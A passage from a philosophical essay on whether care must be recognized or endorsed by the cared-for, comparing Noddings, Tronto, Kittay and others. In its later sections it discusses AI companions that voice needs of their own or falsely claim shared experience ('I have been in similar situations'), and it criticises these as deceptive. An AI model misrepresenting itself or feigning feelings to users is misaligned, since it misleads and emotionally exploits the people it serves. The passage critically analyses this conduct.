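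Two of the seven warning signs Tronto lists directly concern care-receiving. One is that an institution's staff take needs as given. Suppose an agency decides that each client needs a bath on Tuesdays and Fridays, then checks only whether its workers gave the baths. Its records could be perfect even if half the clients wanted help with something else. Tronto concludes that an institution that treats needs as fixed is likely to cause harm in trying to meet them.

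In some care homes, the staff don't let residents judge their own care because they think residents lack expertise. They may even treat a resident's suggestions as resistance. An old man who keeps pushing away his tray may be trying to show that dinner comes too early, but the staff will describe him as difficult in his file. More surveys won't help much if the staff already discount what residents think.

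Listening to complaints doesn't resolve every case. Tronto describes a manager who hears that a home health aide may have taken a little money from a frail client's dresser. The aide may be a thief, or the client may have mislaid the money and become anxious about it. Aides are scarce and badly paid, so firing one has its own drawbacks. The complaint is a response to the care, but the manager can't tell from it what happened.

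Tronto has no formula for such a case. She wants every institution to have a place where people can argue about needs and how to meet them. Home care workers, for instance, mostly work alone in separate households, so she proposes paid time for them to meet, compare problems and influence the rules they work under. She disagrees here with Noddings, who takes the family as the model for care institutions. Tronto replies that families can leave much unspoken, such as who is in charge and how each person likes things done, while people in an institution have to work these things out deliberately.

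### Tronto and Noddings compared

Tronto and Noddings agree that carers misjudge needs and should keep checking, but they value the response for different reasons. Tronto mainly wants information about the need, so a negative response is useful too. For Noddings, the response also sustains the carer and completes the relation. The baby's scream leaves his father's care incomplete for Noddings, but it is the kind of response that Tronto's fourth phase is meant to take into account.

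Noddings and Tronto also explain carers' exhaustion differently. Noddings stresses the lack of a response, while Tronto focuses on the nurse who has had no lunch break and still has a patient to look after. A grateful patient might help with the problem Noddings describes, but the nurse would still need to eat. Tronto also warns that carers may take out their anger on the people in their care.

Noddings leaves outsiders less room to judge care than Tronto does, because her definition requires recognition that only the cared-for can supply. Bennett considers the lack of a role for third parties a weakness in Noddings's account, but allows that it may reflect different aims. Noddings mostly writes about pairs of people, while Tronto wants an ethic that also works for a city or a hospital.

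Tronto's account also makes it easier to say that care partly succeeded, which Noddings's two conditions don't readily allow. In 1993 Tronto could sound just as strict, since she wrote as if a need were either met or not. By 2013 she was asking whether care was sufficient, successful or complete, which leaves room for degrees. In Tronto's terms, the phases of the school's care for the girl who skipped a grade fitted together badly, since the school met her need without much attentiveness.

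Tronto has a political reason for counting bad care as care. Following the philosopher Uma Narayan, she notes that defenders of British rule in India presented it as care for the Indians, whom it would supposedly civilise and convert. Anyone who assumes that care is good by definition will find it harder to object to a project described as care.

### Does Tronto require recognition?

In her conversation with Potma, Eva Kittay says that Noddings's completion of care also appears in Tronto, as the final phase of care, and that the idea has remained relatively underdeveloped. According to Bennett, Kittay's 2019 book *Learning from My Daughter* reads Tronto the same way. Bennett thinks this reading is mistaken, but the abstract of Bennett's own article lists Tronto with Noddings and Kittay as someone whose work contains the requirement that care be completed in its reception.

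Bennett's argument depends on the kind of definition Tronto offers. A *stipulative* definition fixes the meaning of a word, and if Tronto had stipulated that care includes all four phases, an action that nobody received as care would not be care. Bennett thinks Tronto's definition is *explicative*: it keeps much of the word's ordinary sense and gives the word an additional use. The four phases describe what people do when they care and serve as an ideal for assessing it. Tronto admits that real care will rarely match the ideal. When the cared-for doesn't receive an action as care, the right conclusion is that the care may have been less than optimal, and people can then discuss why.

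The best evidence for Kittay's reading is in *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, where Tronto writes that "care is not complete until the need is met". "Complete" is Noddings's word, but Tronto uses it to mean that the need has been met. In the same sentence, she says that a baby or a patient in a coma may not thank anyone. On her account, care can therefore be complete even if the cared-for doesn't know that anyone cared.

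That sentence brings Tronto closer to Bubeck's definition of care by its results, though Tronto doesn't make a person's moral worth depend on succeeding. In *Moral Boundaries* she asks that a good person *strive* to meet the demands of care, and notes that this wording leaves room for failure. A volunteer whose van breaks down while she is delivering a meal has still tried to care, even though her client is still hungry.

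Bennett is therefore right about recognition. Tronto says care needs some response, and a response can be much less than recognition. Engster also separates the two. He rejects Kittay's endorsement condition but keeps responsiveness in an objective standard of good care. Suppose a man recovers from a coma and never learns that a nurse turned him every few hours to prevent bedsores. If his skin is healthy, Tronto can say the nurse's care met his need and was complete. Kittay would still ask whether he took it up as care.

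## Must care be recognized or endorsed to count as care?

In her interview with Potma, Kittay allowed that an unconscious person can't consciously take up care, but she thought his body can, and that carers can treat it with dignity. She requires endorsement when the person being cared for is awake and has a view of what is going on.

Kittay speaks of "taking up" care because she thinks "receiving" makes the cared-for sound passive. Disabled people have good reason to object to that. Kittay (2020), in *The ethics of care*, quotes the British Council of Organisations of Disabled People, which complained that the idea that disabled people need to be "looked after" had turned many of them into passive recipients of professional intervention. The Council added that this might suit service providers' careers. Kittay takes the complaint seriously, but her daughter Sesha depends on carers for almost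 everything, so she can't simply drop care in favour of independence. Bennett reports that Kittay wants an ethic that both disabled people and carers can embrace.

### The argument in three premises

Kittay gives her fullest argument in *Learning from My Daughter* (2019). Going by the passages that Bennett quotes, it has three premises:

1. Care aims at the flourishing of the cared-for, for that person's own sake.
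2. "Care" is an achievement word, so a carer who doesn't achieve this aim has not cared.
3. If the cared-for has a point of view, the carer achieves the aim only when he takes up what she did as care.

On Kittay's view, a carer has not cared for someone who never takes up her efforts, however hard she tried. Kittay means this only of care in the full moral sense, which she writes in capitals as CARE. In lower case the word keeps its everyday meaning, so she can accept a nurse's claim to have cared for forty patients last week.

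According to the first premise, meeting needs is a means to something further. A farmer who fattens a pig for slaughter meets many of its needs, but not for the pig's sake. The premise also implies that endorsement isn't sufficient for care. A man may be grateful to a friend who keeps buying him whisky, but if the whisky is ruining his life, his gratitude doesn't turn the gifts into care. Kittay adds that carers must refuse demands that would harm other people or treat the carer unjustly.

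Critics can accept this premise. In *Towards an Aristotelian Theory of Care*, Steyl (2019) rejects Kittay's conclusion but also ties care to flourishing. He defines the needs that matter to care as those a person can't flourish without meeting. The dispute is mainly about the other two premises.

### Care as an achievement

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished task words from achievement words in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Task words such as "search" and "treat" describe what someone is doing. Achievement words such as "find" and "cure" also mean that it had a certain result. Bennett explains the difference with a man who has lost his keys. If he says he has found them but the keys turn out to be someone else's, he was wrong and has to keep searching. He can search assiduously, but it makes no sense to say he found the keys assiduously.

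Ryle also noticed that people know without investigation what they are trying to do, but may have to investigate whether they have done it. This fits Kittay's view. If "care" is an achievement word, a carer can be certain that she is trying to care and still have to find out whether she has cared.

In Kittay's best-known example, someone tries to water a parched plant with a glass of clear liquid that turns out to be vinegar. Kittay expects most people to agree that this person has failed to care for the plant, despite her good intentions.

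If a carer fails only because the other person doesn't take up her care, Kittay is still willing to praise her for altruism, heroism or good-heartedness, but not as a carer.

Bennett doubts that "care" works like "cure". English uses "treat" for what a doctor does while she is still trying and "cure" for what she has done if the patient gets well. It has no such pair of words for care, and "she is caring for him" sounds much more like "she is treating him" than "she is curing him". Care also has no natural end, since a carer who has met one need keeps watching for the next.

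Care might be an achievement even though it has no finish. Ryle counted some lasting things as achievements, such as keeping a secret or holding an enemy at bay. A woman who has kept a secret for ten years has succeeded every day so far and could still fail tomorrow. If care is an achievement of this sort, "completion" would be an awkward name for its success.

Bennett's complaint that Kittay confuses care with *good* care is harder to answer. Suppose the staff of a nursing home keep an old man clean and fed but handle him roughly, and he hates it. Most people would say he gets bad care. In Kittay's sense he gets no CARE at all, so the term doesn't distinguish his treatment from that of a man the staff leave in a dirty bed. Kittay can reply that neither man gets CARE but the first gets more lower-case care. But then much of the comparison relies on the ordinary sense of the word, and it isn't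 clear what the capitalized term adds.

Kittay denies that she is simply stipulating a meaning, and says her view rests on a strong and widely shared intuition. Bennett still thinks the definition is stipulative, and that an intuition doesn't settle a moral question merely by being popular. Bennett prefers a scale. An action has to pass some threshold to count as care, and above it the action may be good or even optimal, meaning the best anyone could have done in the circumstances. Bennett offers no way to measure these degrees, and admits that the threshold is easier to picture for a nurse than for a parent. Still, the scale can accommodate the old man's rough but adequate washing.

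### Failure without blame

Steyl objects to the second premise because it hides why care fails. He imagines that the person with the plant had been cooking with vinegar earlier and had left a glass of it nearby. A more thoughtful person would have remembered this, or at least sniffed the glass. Someone else might have had no reason to be suspicious. Kittay's account treats the two cases alike because the plant dies in both, but the careless person has something to learn and the unsuspecting one does not.

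Steyl defines an action as caring if it aims to meet a need of the relevant kind, whether or not it succeeds. He gives an example from Karen Hesse's novel *Out of the Dust*, in which a girl called Billie Jo and her mother have both been badly burned. Billie Jo's hands are still raw and swollen, and she fumbles with a pitcher as she tries to give her mother water. Steyl thinks she is caring for her mother even if her mother stays thirsty.

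Steyl separates *good* care, in which the carer acts as she should, from *ideal* care, which also succeeds. The driver in Collins's example, who got stuck in traffic with the injured dog, gave good care that wasn't ideal. Steyl concedes in a footnote that such cases may not refute Kittay, because she may be making a claim about how to use the word "care" rather than about who deserves credit. Kittay's willingness to praise the failed carer's good heart supports that reading.

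Bennett agrees with much of this but disputes Steyl's claim that Kittay and Noddings require care to actually meet needs. Bennett says they require recognition, and that both describe carers who rightly refuse a request and go on caring. Bennett also thinks that any talk of success moves the discussion back towards a simple yes or no, which the idea of degrees was supposed to replace.

It seems possible to keep the best of both views by judging how well a carer acted separately from how well things turned out. Each is a matter of degree, and one can be high when the other is low. Billie Jo acted very well, though things perhaps turned out badly. A careless nurse who gives the right pill by luck has acted badly with a good result. Bennett's scale is more useful if it keeps the two separate.

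### From benefit to endorsement

Even if care has to succeed, it doesn't follow that the cared-for has to endorse it. The plant can't endorse anything, but its brown leaves are enough to show that the person who gave it vinegar failed. The example therefore supports judging care by its results, and by that test, giving the plant water would have counted as care without any endorsement.

The comparison with curing has the same limit. Bennett describes a patient in a coma who catches pneumonia. His doctors cure it, but he stays in the coma and never knows he was ill. If care resembles cure, it should also be able to succeed without the patient's knowledge. Kittay answers that an unconscious man's body takes up the care. But for a body, taking up care seems to amount to benefiting from it. So Kittay needs to explain why benefit is enough while he is unconscious but stops being enough when he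 wakes.

Bennett thinks another difference between people and plants spoils the analogy. People can notice and benefit from an effort that fails, while a plant gets nothing from the good intentions of the person who poisons it. For example, a boy makes soup for his sick mother, and she can't keep it down. The soup does nothing for her hunger, but she is glad that he made it and feels less alone. Kittay herself says that experiencing someone's desire to care can contribute to a person's flourishing.

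It also matters what the cared-for has to endorse. Engster describes Kittay's condition as endorsement of the goods or benefits that the carer provides. In the interview with Potma, however, Kittay asks that the cared-for take up the carer's actions *as care*. A woman might paint white edges on the steps outside her neighbour's flat because his sight is failing. He is delighted and uses them daily, but assumes that the landlord was following some regulation. He endorses the benefit without knowing that anyone cared. It would be odd to say that she hasn't cared for him until he finds out, though he might well be happier if he knew.

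Kittay's remark that parents may not have cared if their children never thank them allows the person cared for to endorse the care long afterwards. A later response can affect whether an earlier act counts as care without changing the act itself, just as whether a shot won the match can depend on what happens in the hour after it.

But some people never get the chance to endorse the care they received. A mother holds her protesting two-year-old still for a vaccination, and the child dies in an accident the following year, before she is old enough to see the point of it. It would be cruel, and surely false, to say that the vaccination wasn't an act of care. Kittay could say that the child *would* have endorsed it. That gives the right answer here, but it replaces something the cared-for does with someone else's judgement about her. This is a considerable change for an account meant to give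 the cared-for an active part.

### Does endorsement keep out paternalism?

Kittay calls paternalism "maternalism", and she says that people who act this way think they know what is good for the other person. Her condition is supposed to distinguish care from this. If good care requires endorsement, and paternalism imposes a good that the person doesn't endorse, then good care can't be paternalistic. The condition also gives carers a reason to find out what the cared-for person wants, as Peggy did when she followed Sesha's eyes to the falling leaf.

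Engster thinks endorsement doesn't reliably separate good care from bad or effectively protect people against paternalistic abuse.

On the first count, endorsement can mislead in both directions. An old woman has a helper who answers her telephone, discourages her friends from visiting and manages her money badly. The woman thanks the helper every day and says she couldn't manage without her. A man with dementia has started driving through red lights, so his daughter takes away his car keys, and he stays furious until he dies. Someone who sorted these cases by endorsement would approve of the helper and doubt the daughter. Kittay can exclude the helper because the arrangement doesn't serve the old woman's flourishing, but that relies on her first premise rather than on endorsement. She has no such answer in the daughter's case, because she makes endorsement a necessary condition.

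Second, a requirement of later endorsement gives people little protection at the moment they need it, because any carer about to overrule somebody can think "he'll thank me later." She can sincerely predict his endorsement, act against his wishes, and find out years afterwards that she was wrong.

Even if a person later thanks the carer, that may not show that the carer avoided paternalism. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes two kinds of paternalism by the standard against which a person's current judgement is mistaken. Paternalism is internal when that standard belongs to the person's own outlook, including his "true" or "ideal" self, and external when it doesn't. A wife who hides her husband's cigarettes the day after he swore to give them up appeals to his own standard. A doctor who gives a Jehovah's Witness blood against the patient's settled convictions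 appeals to a standard outside the patient's outlook. If the husband thanks his wife a year later, that is fair evidence that she understood what he really wanted, but she still overrode his judgement at the time by hiding his cigarettes.

An intervention can also produce the endorsement that later seems to justify it. A husband talks his wife out of taking a job she wants. Ten years later, having arranged her life around staying at home, she says he was right. She may be correct, or she may have adapted to the only life she had.

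The difficulty is worst for people who can't say what they think, and Kittay cares most about them. She used the example of the plant in an article about Ashley, a profoundly disabled girl in Seattle. In 2004, when Ashley was six, doctors gave her high doses of oestrogen to stop her growing and removed her womb and breast buds, all at her parents' request. Her parents said a smaller body would make her more comfortable and easier to carry. Kittay opposed the treatment. According to her list of publications (Kittay, 2026), she belonged to a working group on such cases and dissented from its compromise.

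Ashley could neither agree nor object to the surgery. If she smiles when her father lifts her, her parents may take it as implicit endorsement of everything that made lifting her possible. Kittay could reply that Ashley is smiling at her father, not at the surgery, which seems right. But the endorsement condition doesn't determine which reading is correct, and the people who interpret the smile are often the ones whose decisions are in question.

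Where a person can give consent, it protects against paternalism more directly than Kittay's test does. A patient may agree to an operation by a surgeon he finds cold, and never think of it as care. Surgeons may operate on another patient against his will, and he may be glad of it afterwards. The second patient is the one who can complain of paternalism, yet his case passes Kittay's test and the first patient's does not.

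### Engster's objective standard

Engster proposes to judge good care by an objective standard that doesn't depend on what the carer or the cared-for thinks. He bases this standard on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's theory of rational care.

*Welfare and Rational Care* (Darwall, 2002) explains what is good for a person in terms of care. Something is good for her if it is what one ought to want for her, for her own sake, insofar as one cares about her. Most people would explain it the other way round and say that caring about someone means wanting what is good for her. Darwall's theory helps explain what is good for people who have stopped wanting things for themselves. A man in a deep depression may not want to eat or see his friends. His sister wants both for him because she cares about him, and if she has good reason to want them, they are good for him even though he doesn't want them.

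A person can therefore be mistaken about his own good. In *Darwall on Rational Care* (2006), Joseph Raz agrees with Darwall that a life that is good for someone need not be the life he thinks is good for him, or consist in getting what he desires.

On its own, the theory could easily justify paternalism. Engster amends it by adding care ethics' demands for attentiveness, responsiveness and respect. On this amended theory, good care roughly means seeking what a rationally caring person would want for the cared-for, while paying attention to him, adjusting to his responses and treating him with respect.

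This fits the case of the man with dementia better than endorsement does. Anyone who cared about him would not want him to crash the car, so taking the keys can be good care even though he never accepts it. The daughter still has to do it well. If she pretends that the keys are lost, she fails to respect him, and if she never notices that he now sits at home all day, she isn't responding to what the loss has done to him. She might respond by driving him to his club on Thursdays.

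It is less clear how much protection the new standard gives. Someone has to decide what a rationally caring person would want, and the professionals whom disabled people complained about presumably thought their decisions were rational. The protection also depends on whether respect gives a competent adult a veto when he refuses care. If it does, good care again requires his agreement, though as consent beforehand rather than endorsement. If it doesn't, a carer who trusts her own judgement may overrule him. In any case, a veto gives people like Sesha and Ashley less protection, because others tend to defer to a person's choices only when they think she is competent to make them.

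Still, the objective standard, unlike endorsement, allows an outsider to say that the old woman's grateful dependence on her helper is bad for her, and to say the same of the carer who is sure that she knows best.

### What Kittay could reply

Kittay's best reply starts from her first premise. If care aims at flourishing, and a person's flourishing partly consists in how his life is for him, then his point of view is part of what the carer is trying to improve. In *Disability, dependency, and care*, on the *Careful Thinking* podcast, Kittay says that Sesha has a good life because she can find joy, particularly in complicated music. A carer who took her to concerts that bored her would do nothing for her flourishing, even if the orchestra was excellent. This explains why waking up makes a difference. An unconscious man can't find anything good or bad, so his carers can only serve his body,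 but once he is awake they can also fail him by neglecting how his life is for him.

Kittay could also stop asking for endorsement of every act. She describes care as developing over time, with a skilful carer changing her approach when it doesn't work. A boy may loathe every visit to the dentist and still take up his mother's care as a whole. Even the man with dementia may have welcomed his daughter's help with everything except the keys.

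These replies save part of the third premise by making it plausible that a carer hasn't fully succeeded if the person she cares for never finds anything of value in what she does. They don't show that he must see it *as care*, since Sesha can love the music without thinking about who bought the tickets. They also don't cover benefits that don't depend on anyone's experience, such as those of vaccination. And "fully" allows for degrees of success, as Bennett wanted from the start.

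On abuse, Kittay could say that no definition of care will stop an abuser, and could fairly defend the condition as a way to make honest carers pay attention to the person they care for. But Engster's requirements of attentiveness and responsiveness serve the same purpose without implying that the daughter with the car keys failed to care.

### Reception as evidence

Even if reception is evidence of good care rather than part of its definition, carers still have to pay close attention to it. Steyl leaves endorsement out of his definition, yet he insists that even a very wise carer must listen to the people she cares for, because they have special access to their own needs. The old man in the nursing home knows that the washing hurts, and the staff may have no other way to learn it.

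Evidence varies in strength, however, and other evidence can outweigh it. The old woman's thanks would be stronger evidence if she knew where her money was going and had someone else to turn to. The driver's anger is excellent evidence that he has lost something important and that his daughter should try to replace it, though it doesn't show that she should return the keys. A definition of care based only on whether he endorsed her action leaves out that information.

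The change also affects what the cared-for owes the carer. Kittay subtitled a 2014 essay on the completion of care "with implications for a duty to receive care graciously". Such a duty makes sense if the cared-for's response completes the care, because he could then spoil it out of spite. If his response is mainly evidence about the care, politeness can mislead the carer. A patient who praises a dreadful dinner to spare the cook's feelings is being gracious, but he gives the cook no reason to change tomorrow's dinner.

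Reception can also be valuable in itself. The sick mother was better off for knowing that her son had tried, and a patient who notices a nurse's gentleness benefits from that as well as from being washed. Reception can improve care in this way without being what makes it count as care.

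## Can someone feel cared for without having been cared for?

If reception is evidence of care, it can be false evidence, as when a cook hears that a dreadful dinner was delicious. Sometimes the person who gives the evidence doesn't know it is false. He may feel cared for by people who have done nothing for him, or who have done a lot for him without caring about him.

The main accounts all require more than reception. Noddings requires a carer who cares, Kittay requires care to serve the person's flourishing, and Tronto expects somebody to judge the response before relying on it. How much these requirements matter depends on how reception goes wrong without them.

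### Pretending to be cared for

In *Caring*, Noddings asks what a son should do if his mother says she cares for him but he can't feel it. She thinks he should respond as though his mother does care, as long as they have to stay in contact. One reason is that parents, doctors and teachers generally act for people's good, so cooperating with them is in his own interest. But cooperation may produce only obedience and respect, which are not the free response of someone who feels cared for.

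The son of a self-absorbed mother does better if he manages the ethical heroism of seeing everything she does in the best light. He assumes that she cares and that the fault may be his own; he isn't pretending for her sake. Noddings thinks he can do this only if he has experienced somebody as caring.

Pretending is a separate case, which Noddings thinks is more common. The son notices what his mother needs and, out of concern for her, behaves as a well-loved son would. He has become the carer instead of the cared-for. Noddings accepts that his motive is generous, but she calls the result a "fundamental deception" that distorts the relation. If his mother realises what he is doing and responds to it, they can still have a caring relation, with the roles exchanged.

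People can also give a false impression without meaning to. Noddings describes someone so self-centred that he expects everybody's attention. He talks happily about his projects and thrives, much as a cared-for person would, but never notices that anyone is caring for him. His carer may eventually realise that she is irrelevant and withdraw.

It matters what a person pretends. Suppose a daughter brings her father a casserole every Sunday, and he praises it although he can't chew it. He may know that she cares about him, in which case both of Noddings's conditions hold and only his praise of the food is false. But Tronto's account requires an honest response to the food, and without one he will continue to go hungry on Sundays. Or he may enjoy the casserole but think his daughter comes out of duty, and pretend to be touched. Then the meal meets his need, but he doesn't really recognize her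 care.

Pretence adds to Bennett's worry that carers can't tell what a response means. Watching the other person more closely won't always help, because people who pretend for a carer's sake do it when she is watching.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or partner), suggests that people aren't franker with a machine, even though they have no reason to spare its feelings. The companions often expressed needs of their own, and participants felt obliged to reassure and comfort them. This is the reversal of roles that Noddings describes, except that the supposed carer may have no needs at all. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that companions be open about what they are and offer reassurances such as "I don't experience distress when offline", so that users can save their sympathy for relationships in which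 somebody needs it. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) suggest that comforting a chatbot might give people practice in responding to one another, but they weigh this against the risk that people will invest emotion and money in something that can't benefit from either.

### Contentment with too little

A woman in a care home gets one bath a week. In her first month she asked for more, and the staff refused. Two years later she says that one is plenty and thanks them warmly. She means it, so she would tell a stranger the same thing in private. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference*, because she has come to want what she can get.

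This is Tronto's worry about "small mercies" on the scale of one building. Managers who judged their care by the residents' contentment might even find that residents became easier to please as they were offered less.

Nobody can tell from a preference alone whether it is adaptive, since plenty of people really do like one bath a week. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* therefore asks how a patient came to find a preference reasonable. The answer depends partly on which options norms and material conditions made seem possible, and partly on how she interpreted those pressures. The home's staff could ask the woman what she used to want and what she thinks happens to residents who complain. They could also offer her a second weekly bath for a month and see whether she takes it.

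*Adaptive preferences in medicine* aims to explain such preferences without falling into paternalism or relativism. Paternalism is a real danger because almost everyone adjusts to illness and age, often sensibly. A man who loses the use of his legs and comes to enjoy chess more than he ever enjoyed football hasn't necessarily settled for too little. If his doctors dismiss his contentment as mere adaptation, they replace his view of his life with their own, which is roughly what disabled people's organisations complained about.

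Someone who has nobody to talk to at night will compare an AI assistant with silence. Earp and colleagues think that isolated people like him may benefit a good deal, so his gratitude may be justified, but it doesn't show that a chatbot is the best he could have. Earp and colleagues also worry that people who get used to a system that is always available, patient and polite will judge their friends and relatives more harshly. A father could then feel less cared for when his daughter visits on Sundays, even though she does exactly what she always did.

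### The Care Experience Machine

The woman with the lunch-delivery plan was wrong about what she had received from the assistant that praised it. Her thanks were sincere, and she hadn't learned to settle for less. Researchers have found that satisfied users of AI systems sometimes make this mistake. She was mistaken about the help, but people can also be mistaken about the helper. For example, a widow might get sound advice from a financial adviser and wrongly believe that he is fond of her.

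The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could make someone feel she was writing a great novel while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and he asked whether people would plug in for life. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies*, adapts this into a Care Experience Machine, which gives patients the experience of receiving all the care they need without any actual help or human involvement. This raises the question of whether it would be wrong to plug them in.

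Coeckelbergh expects most people to say yes, and he shares the intuition but finds it hard to explain. The easy part of the explanation is that care should do something for people as well as make them feel looked after. A patient who dreams that a physiotherapist has taught him to walk, for example, still can't walk. The machine is therefore a good objection to any account that judges care only by the recipient's experience. Coeckelbergh judges care by *capabilities*, meaning what people are able to do and be. His list of capabilities comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and includes bodily health, attachment to others and control over one's surroundings.

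Coeckelbergh then considers a harder case, in which the machine also gives the patient the experience of having his capabilities back, so that in the tank he walks, sees his friends and plans his week. Coeckelbergh prefers to insist on real capabilities rather than accept that virtual good care is good, but he admits that this adds a requirement to his theory, and he leaves open whether anyone can justify it. He does accept virtual experience as a means, such as a virtual reality game that brings an isolated patient back into contact with other people. He also thinks patients must be able to experience and enjoy their capabilities, so the patient's own experience remains part of good care.

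Noddings can explain more easily what is missing, because her definition never relied on experience alone. The patient believes that a nurse cares for him, but there is no nurse. Condition 1 fails, and on a strict reading so does condition 2. The case is less simple if his daughter plugs him in because she loves him and can't bear his distress. She does care about him, and he does feel cared for, but by an imaginary nurse, so he still hasn't recognized the person who cares about him.

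For Tronto, care depends on what happens to the patient's needs. If nobody feeds him, he will starve while feeling content, and anyone who weighs him can see that the care has failed. If the tank has feeding tubes, it meets some of his needs, but he still has no company. The machine also undermines the fourth phase of care in a way that ordinary neglect doesn't. A nurse can usually learn something from a patient's face because his expression depends partly on what she has done. The machine makes him look content whatever anyone does, so nobody can learn what he needs from his expression.

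Kittay can deny that the patient meets her endorsement condition, even though he would endorse everything. She asks people to take up what a carer *did*, and this patient is grateful for things that nobody did. She can also say that he isn't flourishing, but this reply is weaker. Kittay explains Sesha's good life largely by the joy Sesha finds in it, and the machine could supply any amount of joy. To deny that the patient is flourishing, she needs flourishing to include real activities and real people, a requirement that Coeckelbergh couldn't fully justify. The test of later thanks that Kittay described to Potma may work better. The staff could unplug the patient, explain what had happened and ask whether he was grateful. Some patients would be furious, but a man who had spent the time in severe pain might well thank them.

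Coeckelbergh doubts that real technology fools people this completely. Most people know that a robot isn't human, even when they respond to it as if it were. He wrote this long before chatbots could converse fluently, but people who use an AI assistant today also generally know what it is, though they are more likely to be wrong about whether it cares.

### Can an assistant care?

An assistant can ask good questions, remember that a user's mother is ill and change its tone when he sounds upset. Earp and colleagues would call this *caring behaviour*, which means attending to someone's needs for whatever reason. They distinguish it from *caring about* someone, which means being moved by that person's good for its own sake. A nurse who washes a patient because it is her job shows caring behaviour, whether or not she also cares about him.

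Earp and colleagues think AI systems can offer only caring behaviour. They assume that present systems have no conscious experience, and they point out that a system's helpfulness depends on the company behind it and may stop if the company changes the programming or the user stops paying.

That dependence doesn't settle the matter, because a mother's love also has causes she didn't choose, and a brain injury could end it. The harder question is whether a system, while helping someone, aims at that person's good as an end or only as a means to something else, such as a high score in training. A program might do the former if that only means pursuing the person's good steadily when nothing else rewards it, but a program without experience can't if feeling is also required.

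Rousse (2026) argues in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* that to care, someone must have things *matter* to them. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Caring in this sense needn't be admirable, and Rousse notes that drug cartels care about their business. He thinks current AI systems mostly *cater* to people by giving them what they ask for, while someone who cares will often go against a person's immediate wants for that person's good. But a system could stop catering to people and still not care about them. The assistant that added up the lunch costs went against what the woman seemed to want, yet whether she lost her savings may not have mattered to it.

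Noddings makes condition 1 even harder for a program to meet. In her account, the carer's attention and sense that she must act are partly feelings. When that sense is weak or she resists it, the carer can still care through effort, but she draws on memories of her best moments of caring and being cared for. Engineers train language models on many descriptions of such moments, which isn't the same as having lived through any. For Noddings, good results can't make up for this.

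### When conduct may be enough

For many purposes, people may not need a carer who meets this condition. The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow described a care home where robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents, and the only humans the residents need to speak to are each other, their families and community service workers. They thought this was clearly a dystopia, but a post on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, questions whether that is clear.

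Coeckelbergh points out that people who demand deep feeling from machines often don't get it from hospitals. Much human care is routine, and nurses have too many patients and are expected to keep some professional distance. Machines that took over routine tasks might leave nurses more time to talk to patients. He also suggests that being treated like a thing is less degrading when a machine does it than when a person does. These are good reasons not to reject machines outright, but they don't show that care can do without feeling, since hospitals may be worse for lacking it. In *Artificial agents, good care, and modernity*, Coeckelbergh later concluded that artificial agents fail the criteria of good care, partly because they have no emotions and can't provide human relations. He again asked whether human carers were becoming cogs in a machine.

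The case for conduct is stronger where people mainly want something done. Earp and colleagues mention people too ashamed of a problem to tell a human therapist about it, and disasters in which thousands need support at once. They also cite studies in which people rated AI systems as at least as empathetic as humans in some caring roles. A convincing imitation of empathy may then do more good than real empathy expressed badly.

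Noddings cites contrary evidence from research that found few significant differences between the child-rearing practices of accepting and rejecting parents, but did find differences in how their children behaved. She infers that children somehow feel the attitude itself. But an attitude has to reach a child through something, such as a tone of voice or a moment's delay, which the researchers may not have recorded. If so, the studies show that small details of conduct matter a great deal. A system that reproduced those details might have much the same effect as a parent who meant them.

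### Concern that isn't there

A good imitation of concern also makes it easier to see concern where there is none. People often judge whether someone cares by what she gives up for them. A friend who listens at two in the morning gives up sleep, so her listening is good evidence that she cares. Earp and colleagues note that an AI system's time isn't scarce in this way, so its attention is a weaker sign of care. A user may still respond to that attention as he would to a friend's.

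Earp and colleagues describe a dilemma for designers. If an AI companion keeps reminding users that it is a commercial product, they may be disappointed that it doesn't really care. If it doesn't, they may come to believe it has their best interests at heart and tell it things they would otherwise keep to themselves.

*When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026), which examines AI support for caregivers, cites research in which recipients found artificial empathy convincing until they learned that it came from an AI. Their sense of being understood apparently depended on who they believed was speaking. A chatbot that tells an exhausted daughter it has been in similar situations encourages a false belief about who is speaking. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers a system that pretends to care deceptive, and therefore problematic unless the benefits are large enough.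 This exception is wide, especially if the company that profits from the pretence also estimates the benefits.

Honesty about the system might not be enough either. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, uses the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Christian woos Roxane with words Cyrano feeds him from beneath her balcony. Lange argues that even if Roxane knew, she couldn't hold Christian answerable for words that weren't his, and she isn't talking to Cyrano. The company behind an AI companion is in Cyrano's position. In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexual role-play from its companion app, Replika, and users found their companions "cold" and "distant". They could complain to the companion, but it hadn't made the change. Lange concludes that companies have a strong, though not always decisive, reason not to design products that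 invite the expectations of a personal relationship while they keep the power to change the companion unilaterally. His argument doesn't depend on what, if anything, the AI feels.

A company's power to change the carer later doesn't show that condition 1 fails, however, because that condition concerns whether she cares now. But people who believe that someone cares for them usually expect the care to last, and a user of a companion app has little basis for that expectation.

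### When the carer's side fails or is unknown

If an assistant doesn't care about its users, a user who feels that it does is mistaken. On Noddings's definition, the two have no caring relation, however warm the conversation, and the user's thanks can't complete care that the assistant didn't give.

If nobody knows whether an assistant cares, a user's feeling of being cared for can't settle the question, even if a million other users feel the same way, because the same words from a system with no concern at all would produce the same feeling. The user can still endorse the assistant's advice as useful, but if he accepts it as care, he may be wrong that it was care.

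Tronto's question of whether the need was met can be answered without an opinion about machine consciousness. The woman with the lunch-delivery plan needed to understand before Friday that each sale would lose $2, and her accountant could find out whether she did by talking to her.

Meeting some needs, though, depends on the helper's attitude. A widower can learn from an assistant how to cook for one, and his daughter can see from his weight whether it worked. But he may also need somebody to be glad he called. A program that doesn't care hasn't met that need, even if he believes it has.

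## What ratings, thanks and continued use show about whether help succeeded

The company that runs an AI assistant can't check how things turned out for everyone who asked about a business plan. It mostly sees what people do on its own website, so it has to judge the help from signs of approval such as ratings, thanks and continued use. What a sign of approval can show depends on who gave it, when, and what that person was reacting to.

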